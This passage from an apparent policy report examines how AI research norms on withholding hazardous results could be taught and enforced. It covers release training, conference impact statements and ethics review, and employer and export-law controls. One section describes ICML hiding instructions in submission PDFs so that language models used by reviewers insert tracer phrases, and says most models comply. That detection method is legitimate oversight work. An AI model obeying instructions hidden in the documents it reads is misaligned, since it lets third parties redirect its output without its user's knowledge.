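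Three other findings bear on how a university might organise release training:

- **Compulsory courses** produced smaller gains in knowledge than voluntary ones, perhaps because volunteers are more motivated, but had no clear disadvantage for other outcomes. A voluntary course would miss researchers who don't think their work could be dangerous, so this isn't a strong reason to make release training optional.
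- **Longer courses** did not produce better results when Katsarov and colleagues analysed knowledge and judgement separately. With all outcomes combined, courses shorter than five hours did worse than longer ones, which is a warning to anyone who hopes that a single lecture will be enough.
- **Lessons inside other courses** had smaller effects than separate courses in earlier reviews. This counts against Righetti and Boulanin's plan to discuss misuse in core robotics classes. But Katsarov and colleagues thought the reason was probably that such lessons leave too little room for the many topics in research integrity, and misuse is a single topic.

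These comparisons are less certain than the averages. Katsarov and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, but they chose their final statistical models from hundreds of candidates. The chosen models explained 98% of the differences between studies for judgement (23 effect sizes) and 100% for knowledge (28 effect sizes). A fit that close in so little data probably includes some chance patterns. The advantage of practical courses is the most credible result, since it appeared for several outcomes and persisted when Katsarov and colleagues removed individual studies. They recommended testing such differences by randomly assigning people to two versions of a course that differ in only one respect.

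A newer review, *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024), covers the effects of research integrity courses and how teachers assess them. It was not designed to rank teaching methods.

### Training, mentoring and misbehaviour

Meta-analyses of courses leave out most of what researchers learn from the people around them. In an *Academic Medicine* paper on scientists' misbehaviour, Anderson and colleagues (2007) compared learning from courses with learning from other people. They used a 2002 survey of biomedical and social scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The survey went to 4,160 early-career researchers, of whom 1,479 replied, and 3,600 mid-career researchers, of whom 1,768 replied.

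Respondents reported their own conduct in eight categories of ethically problematic behaviour, and the training and mentoring they had received. Among early-career scientists, those with ethics training were more likely to report problematic behaviour with data. Scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics or research with them, or had given them personal support, were less likely to misbehave, but those whose mentors had advised them on finances or professional survival were more likely to.

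The results for mid-career scientists were more favourable to training. Those who had studied ethics both in separate courses and as part of other courses had lower odds of problematic behaviour involving policies, the use of funds and cutting corners. Ethics mentoring was associated with lower odds only for behaviour involving policies.

The survey cannot support the headline of LabOnline's 2007 article about the research, *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct*. Anderson was milder in the article itself, saying that instruction "promotes familiarity with policies but shows little effect on attitudes" or on later misconduct, and that mentoring can affect behaviour for better or worse.

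The association between training and misbehaviour could arise even if training does not make anyone behave worse. A trained scientist may recognise that dropping an inconvenient data point was wrong and report it, while an untrained colleague who did the same thing sees nothing to report. Laboratories may also arrange training because their work offers more opportunities for misconduct, or because they have already had a scandal. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for gender, type of doctorate, whether the degree was foreign, and discipline, but these adjustments would not rule out either explanation.

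The favourable results for mentoring have a similar weakness. Conscientious students may look for supervisors who talk about ethics, and students in cut-throat laboratories may need more advice on survival. In both cases, the mentoring and the behaviour could have a common cause.

The result could also be due to chance, because Anderson and colleagues tested many kinds of behaviour against several kinds of training and mentoring. Even if training had no effect, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). A single category in which training is associated with worse behaviour is therefore weak evidence of harm.

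The mentoring results still fit how machine learning researchers learn to publish. A supervisor who teaches a student to survive in the profession will probably teach them to post papers quickly. If so, a release course that leaves out supervisors has to counteract their advice. A randomised trial could test whether training supervisors as well makes a difference, which the survey could not.

Later research has not resolved the disagreement. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University in Ethiopia* reports no statistically significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, and cites studies on both sides. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* cites Kalichman's view that we don't know whether integrity education works. Courses have such different aims, and evaluators use such different methods, that the results often can't be compared.

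Other evidence suggests that teaching could do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an attempt to discourage conduct that is doubtful but usually short of fraud. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and they leaned towards the intervention making researchers more willing to rationalise such practices. Other studies it cites found that training can leave people overconfident about handling ethical problems. The paper recommends changing the institutions where researchers work, since most efforts so far have tried to change individuals. One unsuccessful intervention doesn't show that every course will fail, but anyone who tests release training should check whether students become more confident without becoming more accurate.

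### How far do these results apply to misuse?

Many research-integrity courses teach students to avoid things that are nearly always wrong, such as inventing data, whereas release training covers decisions such as withholding a method, which can be right for one paper and wrong for the next. Integrity courses also tend to encourage full reporting, so an evaluator who used a standard integrity questionnaire might give the voice-cloning group a lower score for keeping its model private.

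Evaluations of teaching about misuse would be more relevant. Oeschger and Jenal described discussions among Swiss life scientists that come closer to the subject, though the discussions weren't designed to test teaching. Only one of the institutes represented had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. One participant had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse, and an evaluator could count decisions like that.

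But Oeschger and Jenal did not test the participants before and after the discussions, compare them with other scientists or report on their later conduct.

The same standards would apply to an ethics module in a computing course or an exercise in which computer scientists imagine misuse. If students listed more dangers afterward, the evaluator would know only that they had learned to list dangers. To learn more, the evaluator would have to include some harmless projects, test a comparison class and return when the students had papers of their own.

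### A trial that could answer the question

A trial could recruit laboratories that work on voice cloning, automated hacking and other subjects with obvious potential for misuse. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive release training. The rest would take an equally long course on something else, such as writing reproducible code, and could receive the release training after the trial.

The trial would have to assign whole laboratories, including supervisors, to training or no training, because trained students would probably talk to untrained students in the same laboratory. Two years later, assessors who didn't know which laboratories had received the training would read the papers and check what code, data and models were public.

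In Happe's audit of research on automated hacking, 15% of papers reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse. If training raised this to 30%, a trial of the training would need about 120 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If training raised it only to 20%, the trial would need about 900 in each group. Happe's expanded audit contained 54 papers, so even the smaller trial would have to recruit from several fields.

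Clustering by laboratory would increase these numbers. If a supervisor has a firm policy on releasing models, five papers from that laboratory provide little more information than one. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of papers from each laboratory and ρ measures how similar their release decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of papers from different laboratories) to 1 (identical). The table uses a ρ of 0.2, which is only a guess.

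| Papers from each laboratory | Papers needed in each group | Laboratories needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 144 | 72 |
| 5 | 216 | 44 |
| 10 | 336 | 34 |

A trial with few laboratories therefore has to follow many papers from each. It would also need extra laboratories, since some would drop out or move to safer research topics.

#### Choosing what to count

A course could raise the share of papers that report a countermeasure without making anyone more careful, so that share would be a convenient but unreliable measure of the course's effect. Some researchers already take precautions and don't mention them. If the course taught them to mention these precautions in their papers, the share would rise while their conduct stayed the same. To measure conduct, the assessors would need to ask every laboratory what it had released, what it had withheld and why, and check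 the answers against public repositories.

A trial of release training should not treat more withholding as success. If ten of 100 papers are hazardous, researchers without training might withhold part of four hazardous papers and five harmless ones. After a frightening course, they might withhold part of seven hazardous papers and 25 harmless ones. Withholding would rise from nine papers to 32, but 20 of the 23 additional restrictions would only make it harder for other scientists to check or use harmless work.

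A better course might lead researchers to withhold part of eight hazardous papers and two harmless ones. The number of restricted papers would rise only from nine to ten, so an evaluator who counted restrictions would see almost no effect, even though the researchers had become much better at telling hazardous papers from harmless ones.

The trial therefore needs a separate judgement of which papers are hazardous. A panel of specialists could read each paper without knowing what its authors had decided, and recommend a form of release. The trial should report how often the specialists disagree, because researchers can hardly learn to match a standard that experts don't share. The panel should also be free to recommend publishing everything, or warning defenders first. Otherwise the trial would reward secrecy even where publication helps defenders more than attackers.

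Decisions to withhold will be rare in most laboratories, so the trial could also count requests for advice. Both groups would have access to the same confidential adviser, who would record whether each question concerned a real hazard. These records would show whether trained researchers recognise unusual cases and seek advice about them, and whether the course simply made people anxious about ordinary papers.

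Finally, soon after the course and again two years later, evaluators could ask every participant how they would release the same set of invented results, some dangerous and some harmless. Evaluators could then compare these answers with what the laboratories did with their own papers. If the answers predicted real decisions, universities could test later versions of the course on invented cases, which would take much less work than following hundreds of papers.

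## What have impact statements and ethics review at conferences achieved?

Conferences can reach researchers who would never take a course on misuse, because anyone who wants to publish there has to follow the submission rules. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the negative consequences of their work as well as the benefits. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the proposal's aims as making consequences more visible to other researchers and encouraging work on ways to reduce harm.

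In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring papers to include a broader impact statement covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. About 9% of submissions had no statement, but NeurIPS required one in the final version of every accepted paper.

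Authors had reason to be unsure how reviewers would use the statements. NeurIPS told them that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. Half were 138 words or shorter. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and some of its co-authors had worked mainly on analysing threats, fairness and other ethical issues.

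They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They judged that 185 papers (10%) had effectively opted out. The short statements included 74 ambiguous ones, of which they counted 45 as opt-outs, so the true share could be between 7% and 11%. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications.

To see whether authors discussed harms as much as benefits, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative". Ninety percent of statements contained at least one positive term, with an average of 4.6 per statement, and 80% contained at least one negative term, with an average of 3.6. They called this a crude measure, and an author can use a negative word without saying who might harm whom, or how. The word "malicious" appeared only 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used it.

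Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements more closely. One of the three researchers sorted passages into themes, and all three met periodically to check the sorting. The table shows how many statements covered some of these themes.

| Theme | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
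| Environment | 10% |
| Employment | 6% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |

Authors usually described efficiency, the most common theme, as a technical benefit. Some connected it to a social benefit, such as cheaper deliveries by drone, but others said only that their method was faster. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found authors who warned that malicious people could use their work to impersonate others or spread fake news, but the study did not report how many authors gave such warnings.

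The statements varied widely in how specific they were. One team worked through the effects of its method on parole decisions, while others said that any consequences would depend on how people used the work. Some authors described only benefits, or added a brief warning at the end. One team argued that its method merely improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. If every voice-cloning group reasoned this way, none of their statements would mention the slow drip problem.

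In 27 of the 300 statements, authors said that their work had no foreseeable, no negative or no ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, authors also called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect consequences.

Both teams also cited Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. Respondents tended to be nonchalant about the impact statement and to see it as a burden. Most had spent less than two hours on it, and almost half less than one. They were confused about how reviewers would assess it and wanted examples. But some of those who supported the requirement said that thinking the issues through was the most valuable part, and 16% had sought outside help.

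Before the final statements were available, Carina Prunkl and colleagues set out the possible benefits and risks of such a requirement. The possible benefits were that researchers would anticipate consequences, act on them, become more reflective and coordinate with others. The risks included poor statements and researchers treating ethics as trivial. Ashurst and colleagues used this list to assess the 2020 statements and found some evidence of reflection and coordination, and evidence of both risks. They reported no evidence that researchers had become better at anticipating harm or had changed what they did, the two benefits that matter most for release training.

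### From statement to checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section and introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Its chairs said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now discuss negative consequences anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, though authors could use it for other material.

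NeurIPS still uses a checklist in 2026. Under its guidance, as printed in *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on peer review, authors should mention harmful uses if their work leads directly to them. For instance, someone who improves a generative model might mention deepfakes, but someone who improves a general method for training networks need not. The guidance also suggests ways to reduce harm, including gated release (controlled access). The voice-cloning group would therefore learn from the form that gated release is an option, but not when to choose it.

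Authors can answer the question about consequences very briefly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, says its authors did not believe there were any direct consequences, which may well be true. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) is more specific, listing easier auditing as a benefit and over-reliance on a language model and higher costs as drawbacks. Two papers can't represent thousands, but both answers satisfied the form without requiring a decision about what to release.

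*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes how organisers at NeurIPS 2024 tested an assistant based on language models that checked authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements. Such a tool could prompt an author to reconsider a vague answer, but it could also polish the answer without the author learning anything about the risk.

### Who reads papers for harm?

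NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020, so that specialists could assess papers that worried the technical reviewers. That year it covered only papers with strong technical reviews. Thirteen qualified, according to the organisers' account quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), of which NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that they discuss risks more clearly or remove problematic datasets. The blog's author noted that outsiders, who could not see the process, could not tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. Future authors could therefore learn little from them.

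The next year, NeurIPS extended ethics review to any paper that a reviewer flagged, even if the paper was technically weak, because the organisers wanted the process to educate authors. The table gives their published counts. NeurIPS had no separate dataset track in 2020.

| Year | Main-track papers | Dataset papers | Decisions on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | – | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
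| 2021 | 265 flagged | 10 flagged | 1 main-track paper rejected, 8 accepted on conditions, 1 dataset paper rejected partly for ethical reasons |
| 2022 | 419 flagged | 81 flagged | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 395 flagged | 107 flagged | Not reported |

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers often asked only for a fuller discussion of the risks, but sometimes recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing data and code. Limiting distribution is a decision about release, but the retrospective does not give the number of papers affected. All eight teams with conditional acceptances eventually got their papers in. The problems reviewers found included authors attacking a public system without properly telling its owner before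 publication.

#### Would another reviewer have noticed?

Bengio and colleagues reported that the process was inconsistent. As an experiment, NeurIPS had sent 882 of the 2021 papers to two committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced fewer than one shared paper on average, so the agreement was not just chance. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too.

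The specialists also disagreed. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and only one did in the remaining 26%. Their agreement, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was about 0.49, well below the 0.79 for Navaie's two scorers, who had a different task.

Late in the process, the chairs searched for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some on generating faces or voices. So the voice-cloning group's paper could have passed review without anyone asking about fraud, even though a simple search would have found it. Bengio and colleagues recommended such searches for future conferences, and training to help reviewers decide which papers to flag.

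False alarms were common too. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) found no apparent ethical problem in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers. Reviewers had no space to explain their concerns, and more than 112 papers were flagged without a reason.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers had flagged 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% in 2022, and the organisers thought this meant that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But reviewers might have become less watchful or flagged fewer papers by mistake. The 2022 figure is also uncertain, because the 2023 organisers counted 474 flagged papers for that year, while Luccioni and colleagues had counted 500.

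Most ethics flags had little to do with whether to withhold results. Reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers in 2023, 76 of them for inappropriate applications or impact, the category closest to misuse. They more often cited bias, privacy or inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms. Ethics reviews of these papers, however well done, would have taught researchers little about when to keep a model private.

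#### The procedure in 2026

NeurIPS published its code of ethics in 2023, after a draft in 2022. Authors who break the code can now lose their publication or face sanctions at future conferences. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though. According to the 2026 NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers, they advise on risks and suggest remedies, and the programme committee alone decides. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but this is rare, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

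The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track also narrow the criteria for flagging a paper. They tell reviewers to flag one only if it seems to raise an ethical issue and they don't feel confident enough to assess the problem or suggest a remedy themselves. This should lead to fewer false alarms than in 2022, though a reviewer who is confident but wrong about phone fraud will have no reason to consult a specialist.

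### Other conferences

ICML still appears to require an impact statement from every author. In the version of *Tool-Genesis* (2026) posted online, the "Impact Statement" section contains author instructions that match ICML's template, apparently because nobody replaced them. The instructions call for a statement on ethics and consequences, but in many cases let authors copy a stock sentence saying that none of the potential consequences needs highlighting. They also warn that the sentence will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper.

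On ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), reviewers state whether authors have dealt adequately with possible harm and suggest improvements if not. Like NeurIPS, ICML tells reviewers to reward authors who are candid about harm. This addresses the fear that candor will get a paper rejected, although an author can't know whether a particular reviewer will follow the advice.

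ICLR had taken steps towards ethical standards by 2021, but its published totals show little about how it applies them. ICLR (2026) reported rejecting 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for "procedural/content violations", but did not say how many of these, if any, involved harm to society.

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics rely more on screening. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to justify each flag and ethics chairs to assess it before ordering a full review. NAACL, one of these conferences, reported that reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to the ethics committee in 2021. The conference conditionally accepted seven papers, and NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* says that most of these concerned research on human subjects.

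NAACL reviewers flagged papers at more than twice the rate of NeurIPS reviewers that year, but the two conferences gave reviewers different questions and publish different kinds of work. Organisers also lack comparable figures. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs asked for shared statistics from several conferences so that they could at least predict how many reviewers they would need.

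### Do authors learn foresight or a formality?

Supporters of impact statements can point out that three-quarters of theory authors wrote something in 2020, even though NeurIPS had told them they could opt out. Some researchers found it useful to think about the impact of their work, or asked other people for advice. A student who spends only an hour on a statement might still be considering for the first time who could misuse the work.

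Critics can also cite the hour spent on impact statements as a sign that most authors did the minimum. ICML formally accepts a stock sentence as the statement, which is probably sensible for a paper on an obscure theorem. But authors decide for themselves whether the sentence fits, so a group that has missed a hazard can copy it in good faith.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) adds that conferences raise these questions too late, after researchers have settled on their data, models and methods. This objection is weaker for decisions about release. By the deadline, the voice-cloning group can't easily redesign its system to need an hour of speech instead of ten seconds, but it can still keep the model private if it hasn't already posted it elsewhere.

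There is stronger evidence that impact statements became a formality than that they improved foresight, but most of it concerns what authors wrote in the first year. Every accepted paper in 2020 had to have a statement, so Ashurst and colleagues had no comparable group of authors without one. A conference could create a comparison group. NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its own review process, and ICML's *LLM Policy* describes randomisation to compare two rules for reviewers. Organisers could likewise randomly choose half the authors working on risky topics and ask them exactly what they will release, to whom and when, while asking the other half the usual question. A year later, they could check what each group had put online.

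Ethics reviews may be better teaching material than impact statements. In the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment*, students read NeurIPS's guidelines and review one of five published papers. In the 2025 version, they had to write around 300 words and could then compare their reviews with one another's and later with the official ones. This gives them something like the worked cases that newcomers to security research find in Project Zero's reports. But when NeurIPS accepts a paper, it lets the authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews, so students may never see the cases in which a paper failed.

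Researchers whose papers undergo ethics review may learn less than the students do. In 2021 they replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%), and some improved their papers. Bengio and colleagues did not track these researchers' later projects.

### Rules that conferences do enforce

Conferences are much stricter about the use of AI in writing and reviewing. In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 "reciprocal reviewers" connected with them had used language models in their reviews after agreeing not to (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

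ICML caught reviewers who used language models by hiding instructions in the PDF of each submission. A model given the file was instructed to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. In tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. The organisers checked every suspicious review by hand and estimated the chance of wrongly accusing even one reviewer at 1 in 10,000. They did not have to judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

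NeurIPS had a harder rule to apply in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write the papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and ask for evidence of compliance for another 123.

The organisers used Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and reports what share of them look AI-written. The result depends heavily on passage length. With the default length, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, but with passages of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. The organisers chose the shorter length to reduce the risk of overstating AI use. They also considered other evidence, such as whether authors had denied using AI. Authors in the uncertain group had to provide a version history showing that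 the ideas predated the AI edits.

ICLR rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors who neglect their reviewing duties may lose all their submissions. NeurIPS rejected five main-track papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 combined. These examples involve different conferences, years and offences, so they don't show that conferences judged AI-written reviews to be worse than misuse.

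#### Is it a matter of will?

The likely explanation is that some breaches are easier to prove. ICML could look for two phrases in a review, but no similar test shows whether an author has thought hard enough about fraud. Ethics reviewers disagree about a quarter of the papers they share, so if a conference rejected papers on their advice, rejection would often depend on which reviewers the authors happened to get.

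Yet this can't be the whole explanation, because NeurIPS has enforced a vague rule about AI-written text. It bought a detector, set cautious thresholds and required authors to supply evidence in doubtful cases. It has not made a comparable effort over harmful releases because, as its organisers have said, they designed ethics review to educate authors, not to punish them. In 2020, NeurIPS let authors add missing impact statements later, even though a search could have found every submission without one.

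Organisers also have more to lose when the rules they enforce are broken. Unreliable reviews and machine-written papers waste their reviewers' time and damage trust in the conference, whereas voice cloning harms people outside it. The position-paper organisers justified their policy partly by the effort reviewers would otherwise spend checking AI-written text.

Some rules about release would be fairly easy to check. A conference could search submissions for a short list of topics, such as voice cloning, and require those authors to state what they have released and what they are withholding. It could then test whether a model described as gated really is. Authors might still write a thoughtless plan, and the conference could not recall a model that was already online. NeurIPS already runs similar checks, but to enforce openness. Its 2026 evaluations and datasets track automatically tests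 whether reviewers can open a dataset, and allows restricted access only in rare cases. Authors whose main contribution is a reusable program must release the code when they submit, or give a convincing reason not to.

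## Can employers, funders or governments enforce the norms?

A conference can reject a dangerous paper, but by then the paper is often online. If a conference rejected the voice-cloning group's paper, the group would lose a publication, but anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it. The Partnership on AI pointed out that some AI research never goes through peer review.

Anyone who wants to enforce a publication norm has to step in before researchers upload their work, or control something they will still want afterwards, such as a job, a grant or an account.

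| Enforcer | What it can see | Sanction | Whom it misses | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Drafts, code and models before release | Refusing permission to publish, dismissal | People who work elsewhere or alone | Profit and reputation |
| Government | What researchers submit, or what is already public | Fines and prison | Most researchers abroad | National security, including its own spying |
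| Funder | Proposals and progress reports | Refusing or ending a grant | Company staff and people who need no grant | Results it can show for its money |
| Preprint server or code host | The upload | Removal, closing an account | Anyone who uses another site | More users and more uploads |
| Professional body | Mostly what people complain about | Censure, expulsion | Non-members | The standing of the profession |

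### What employers can stop

Employers can read the draft and test the model before either is released. Google's *AI Principles review process* describes how one large company does this. Reviewers consider new research papers and product ideas. They estimate how much good and harm a technology could do, consult colleagues who know about privacy, security or fairness, and look at earlier decisions on similar cases. If several products might be affected, a council of senior executives decides. Each decision can become a precedent.

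Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* says that a central team carries out ethical reviews before launch. A voice-cloning group inside Google would therefore know where to take a question about release, and it might find a precedent, since Google gives text-to-speech as an example of a past decision. New employees could learn from these decisions much as security researchers learn from published flaws, but outsiders see only the ones that Google chooses to describe.

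Google's internal review also protects the company's interests. In December 2020 Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that Google already checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets, and had added another round of review for "sensitive topics". Shortly before a study of recommendation software came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". According to Fudzilla's *Google to change AI ethics procedures*, the sensitive topics included China and bias in Google's services. After Google ousted two prominent researchers, its research executives tried to regain the staff's trust. They planned a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

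Google DeepMind later tightened its own publication rules. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) summarizes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind reportedly wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. It replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

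#### Caution and commerce look alike

Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind is withholding a paper for safety or for profit, because they do not see the paper. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the laboratory had held back work in which Google's models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

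A laboratory might delay the research on OpenAI to give OpenAI time to fix the weakness, as in coordinated disclosure, or to avoid a public quarrel. The unflattering results about Google's models are harder to see as a danger to anyone else. The embargo also reportedly depends on a paper's strategic value, which is different from its usefulness to a criminal. These reports therefore mostly describe commercial secrecy. But the same reviewers could also stop a hazardous paper, and outsiders would not know whether they had acted for safety or commercial reasons.

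Researchers who dislike an employer's publication rules can leave, so a laboratory that withholds too much risks losing them to one that withholds less. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers thought the stricter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive. Nolan also heard about low morale, a turn towards products, and rivals that offered large salaries or valuable shares, so the rules may have been a small part of the reason.

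In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described debates over whether to keep future models for internal use, or even stop training new ones. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

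This dispute concerns models more than papers, and anonymous sources can't show how many of their colleagues agree. The dispute also makes the pretext problem harder. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, but its own scientists can still use the model to get ahead of competitors, so even employees who sincerely ask for restraint may be asking for something that benefits the company.

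A university group usually faces no comparable review. In 2021 the Partnership on AI found that universities generally had no process for assessing the risks of research, apart from the boards that protect human subjects. The voice-cloning group's supervisor could refuse to approve the upload. A department can also suspend a project, as Minnesota's did over the Linux patches, but only after the maintainers had complained in public.

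### What export law leaves out

A government can punish people whom no employer controls. Governments usually restrict technical information through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad. The US has two main sets of rules, one for weapons (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR) and one for most civilian technology (the Export Administration Regulations).

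The weapons rules could once apply to a surprising amount of ordinary science. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, complained that their definition of technical data was so broad that it was hard to say what it excluded. It covered any unclassified information that people could adapt for making arms. A federal appeals court observed in 1978 that this would include the basic principles of the diesel engine, because armies use trucks. Discussing research could count as exporting it if foreigners might hear. In August 1982 three government departments threatened to use these rules and forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego.

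The civilian regulations now exclude information that is already public, including anything posted online for unrestricted use. They also exclude results from "fundamental research" that researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

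These exemptions protect open science, but they offer no advantage to researchers who limit access out of caution. If the voice-cloning group puts its model online for everyone, the model counts as published and falls outside the regulations. If the group shares the model only with vetted partners, it can't use that exemption and may need to check whether a foreign partner needs a licence. The check would probably be short, since most ordinary software needs no licence for most countries. But a researcher who learned only the export rules could conclude that publishing everything is legally safest.

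Regulators made the same distinction for AI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

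Other recent rules cover companies that build the largest models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories use independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. These rules could affect how a company handles a dangerous model, but they don't require a university group to show anyone a paper before posting it.

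### When the NSA asked to read papers first

The US government once asked academics to let it read their papers before publication. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it and the armed forces had most of the country's advanced knowledge of cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish methods for securing commercial computers. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice that their existing codes were weak.

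In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that its publications and an upcoming symposium might violate arms export law. He gave only his home address. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

The letter still affected the symposium. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, consulted the university's lawyer about papers he had written with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. The lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting the students speak, because Stanford could more easily justify paying to defend a professor. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. An unofficial threat was enough to keep the junior authors from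 speaking. In machine learning, junior authors are also the people most likely to upload the code.

The government's legal position was weak. The Justice Department concluded in a 1978 memorandum that it was unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas, though the memorandum was not binding. Inman tried to have a new law drafted, but an internal NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival". He then looked for a voluntary arrangement.

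#### How the review worked

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members could not assess how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

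An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Taking part was voluntary for authors and journals, and those who did take part didn't have to comply.

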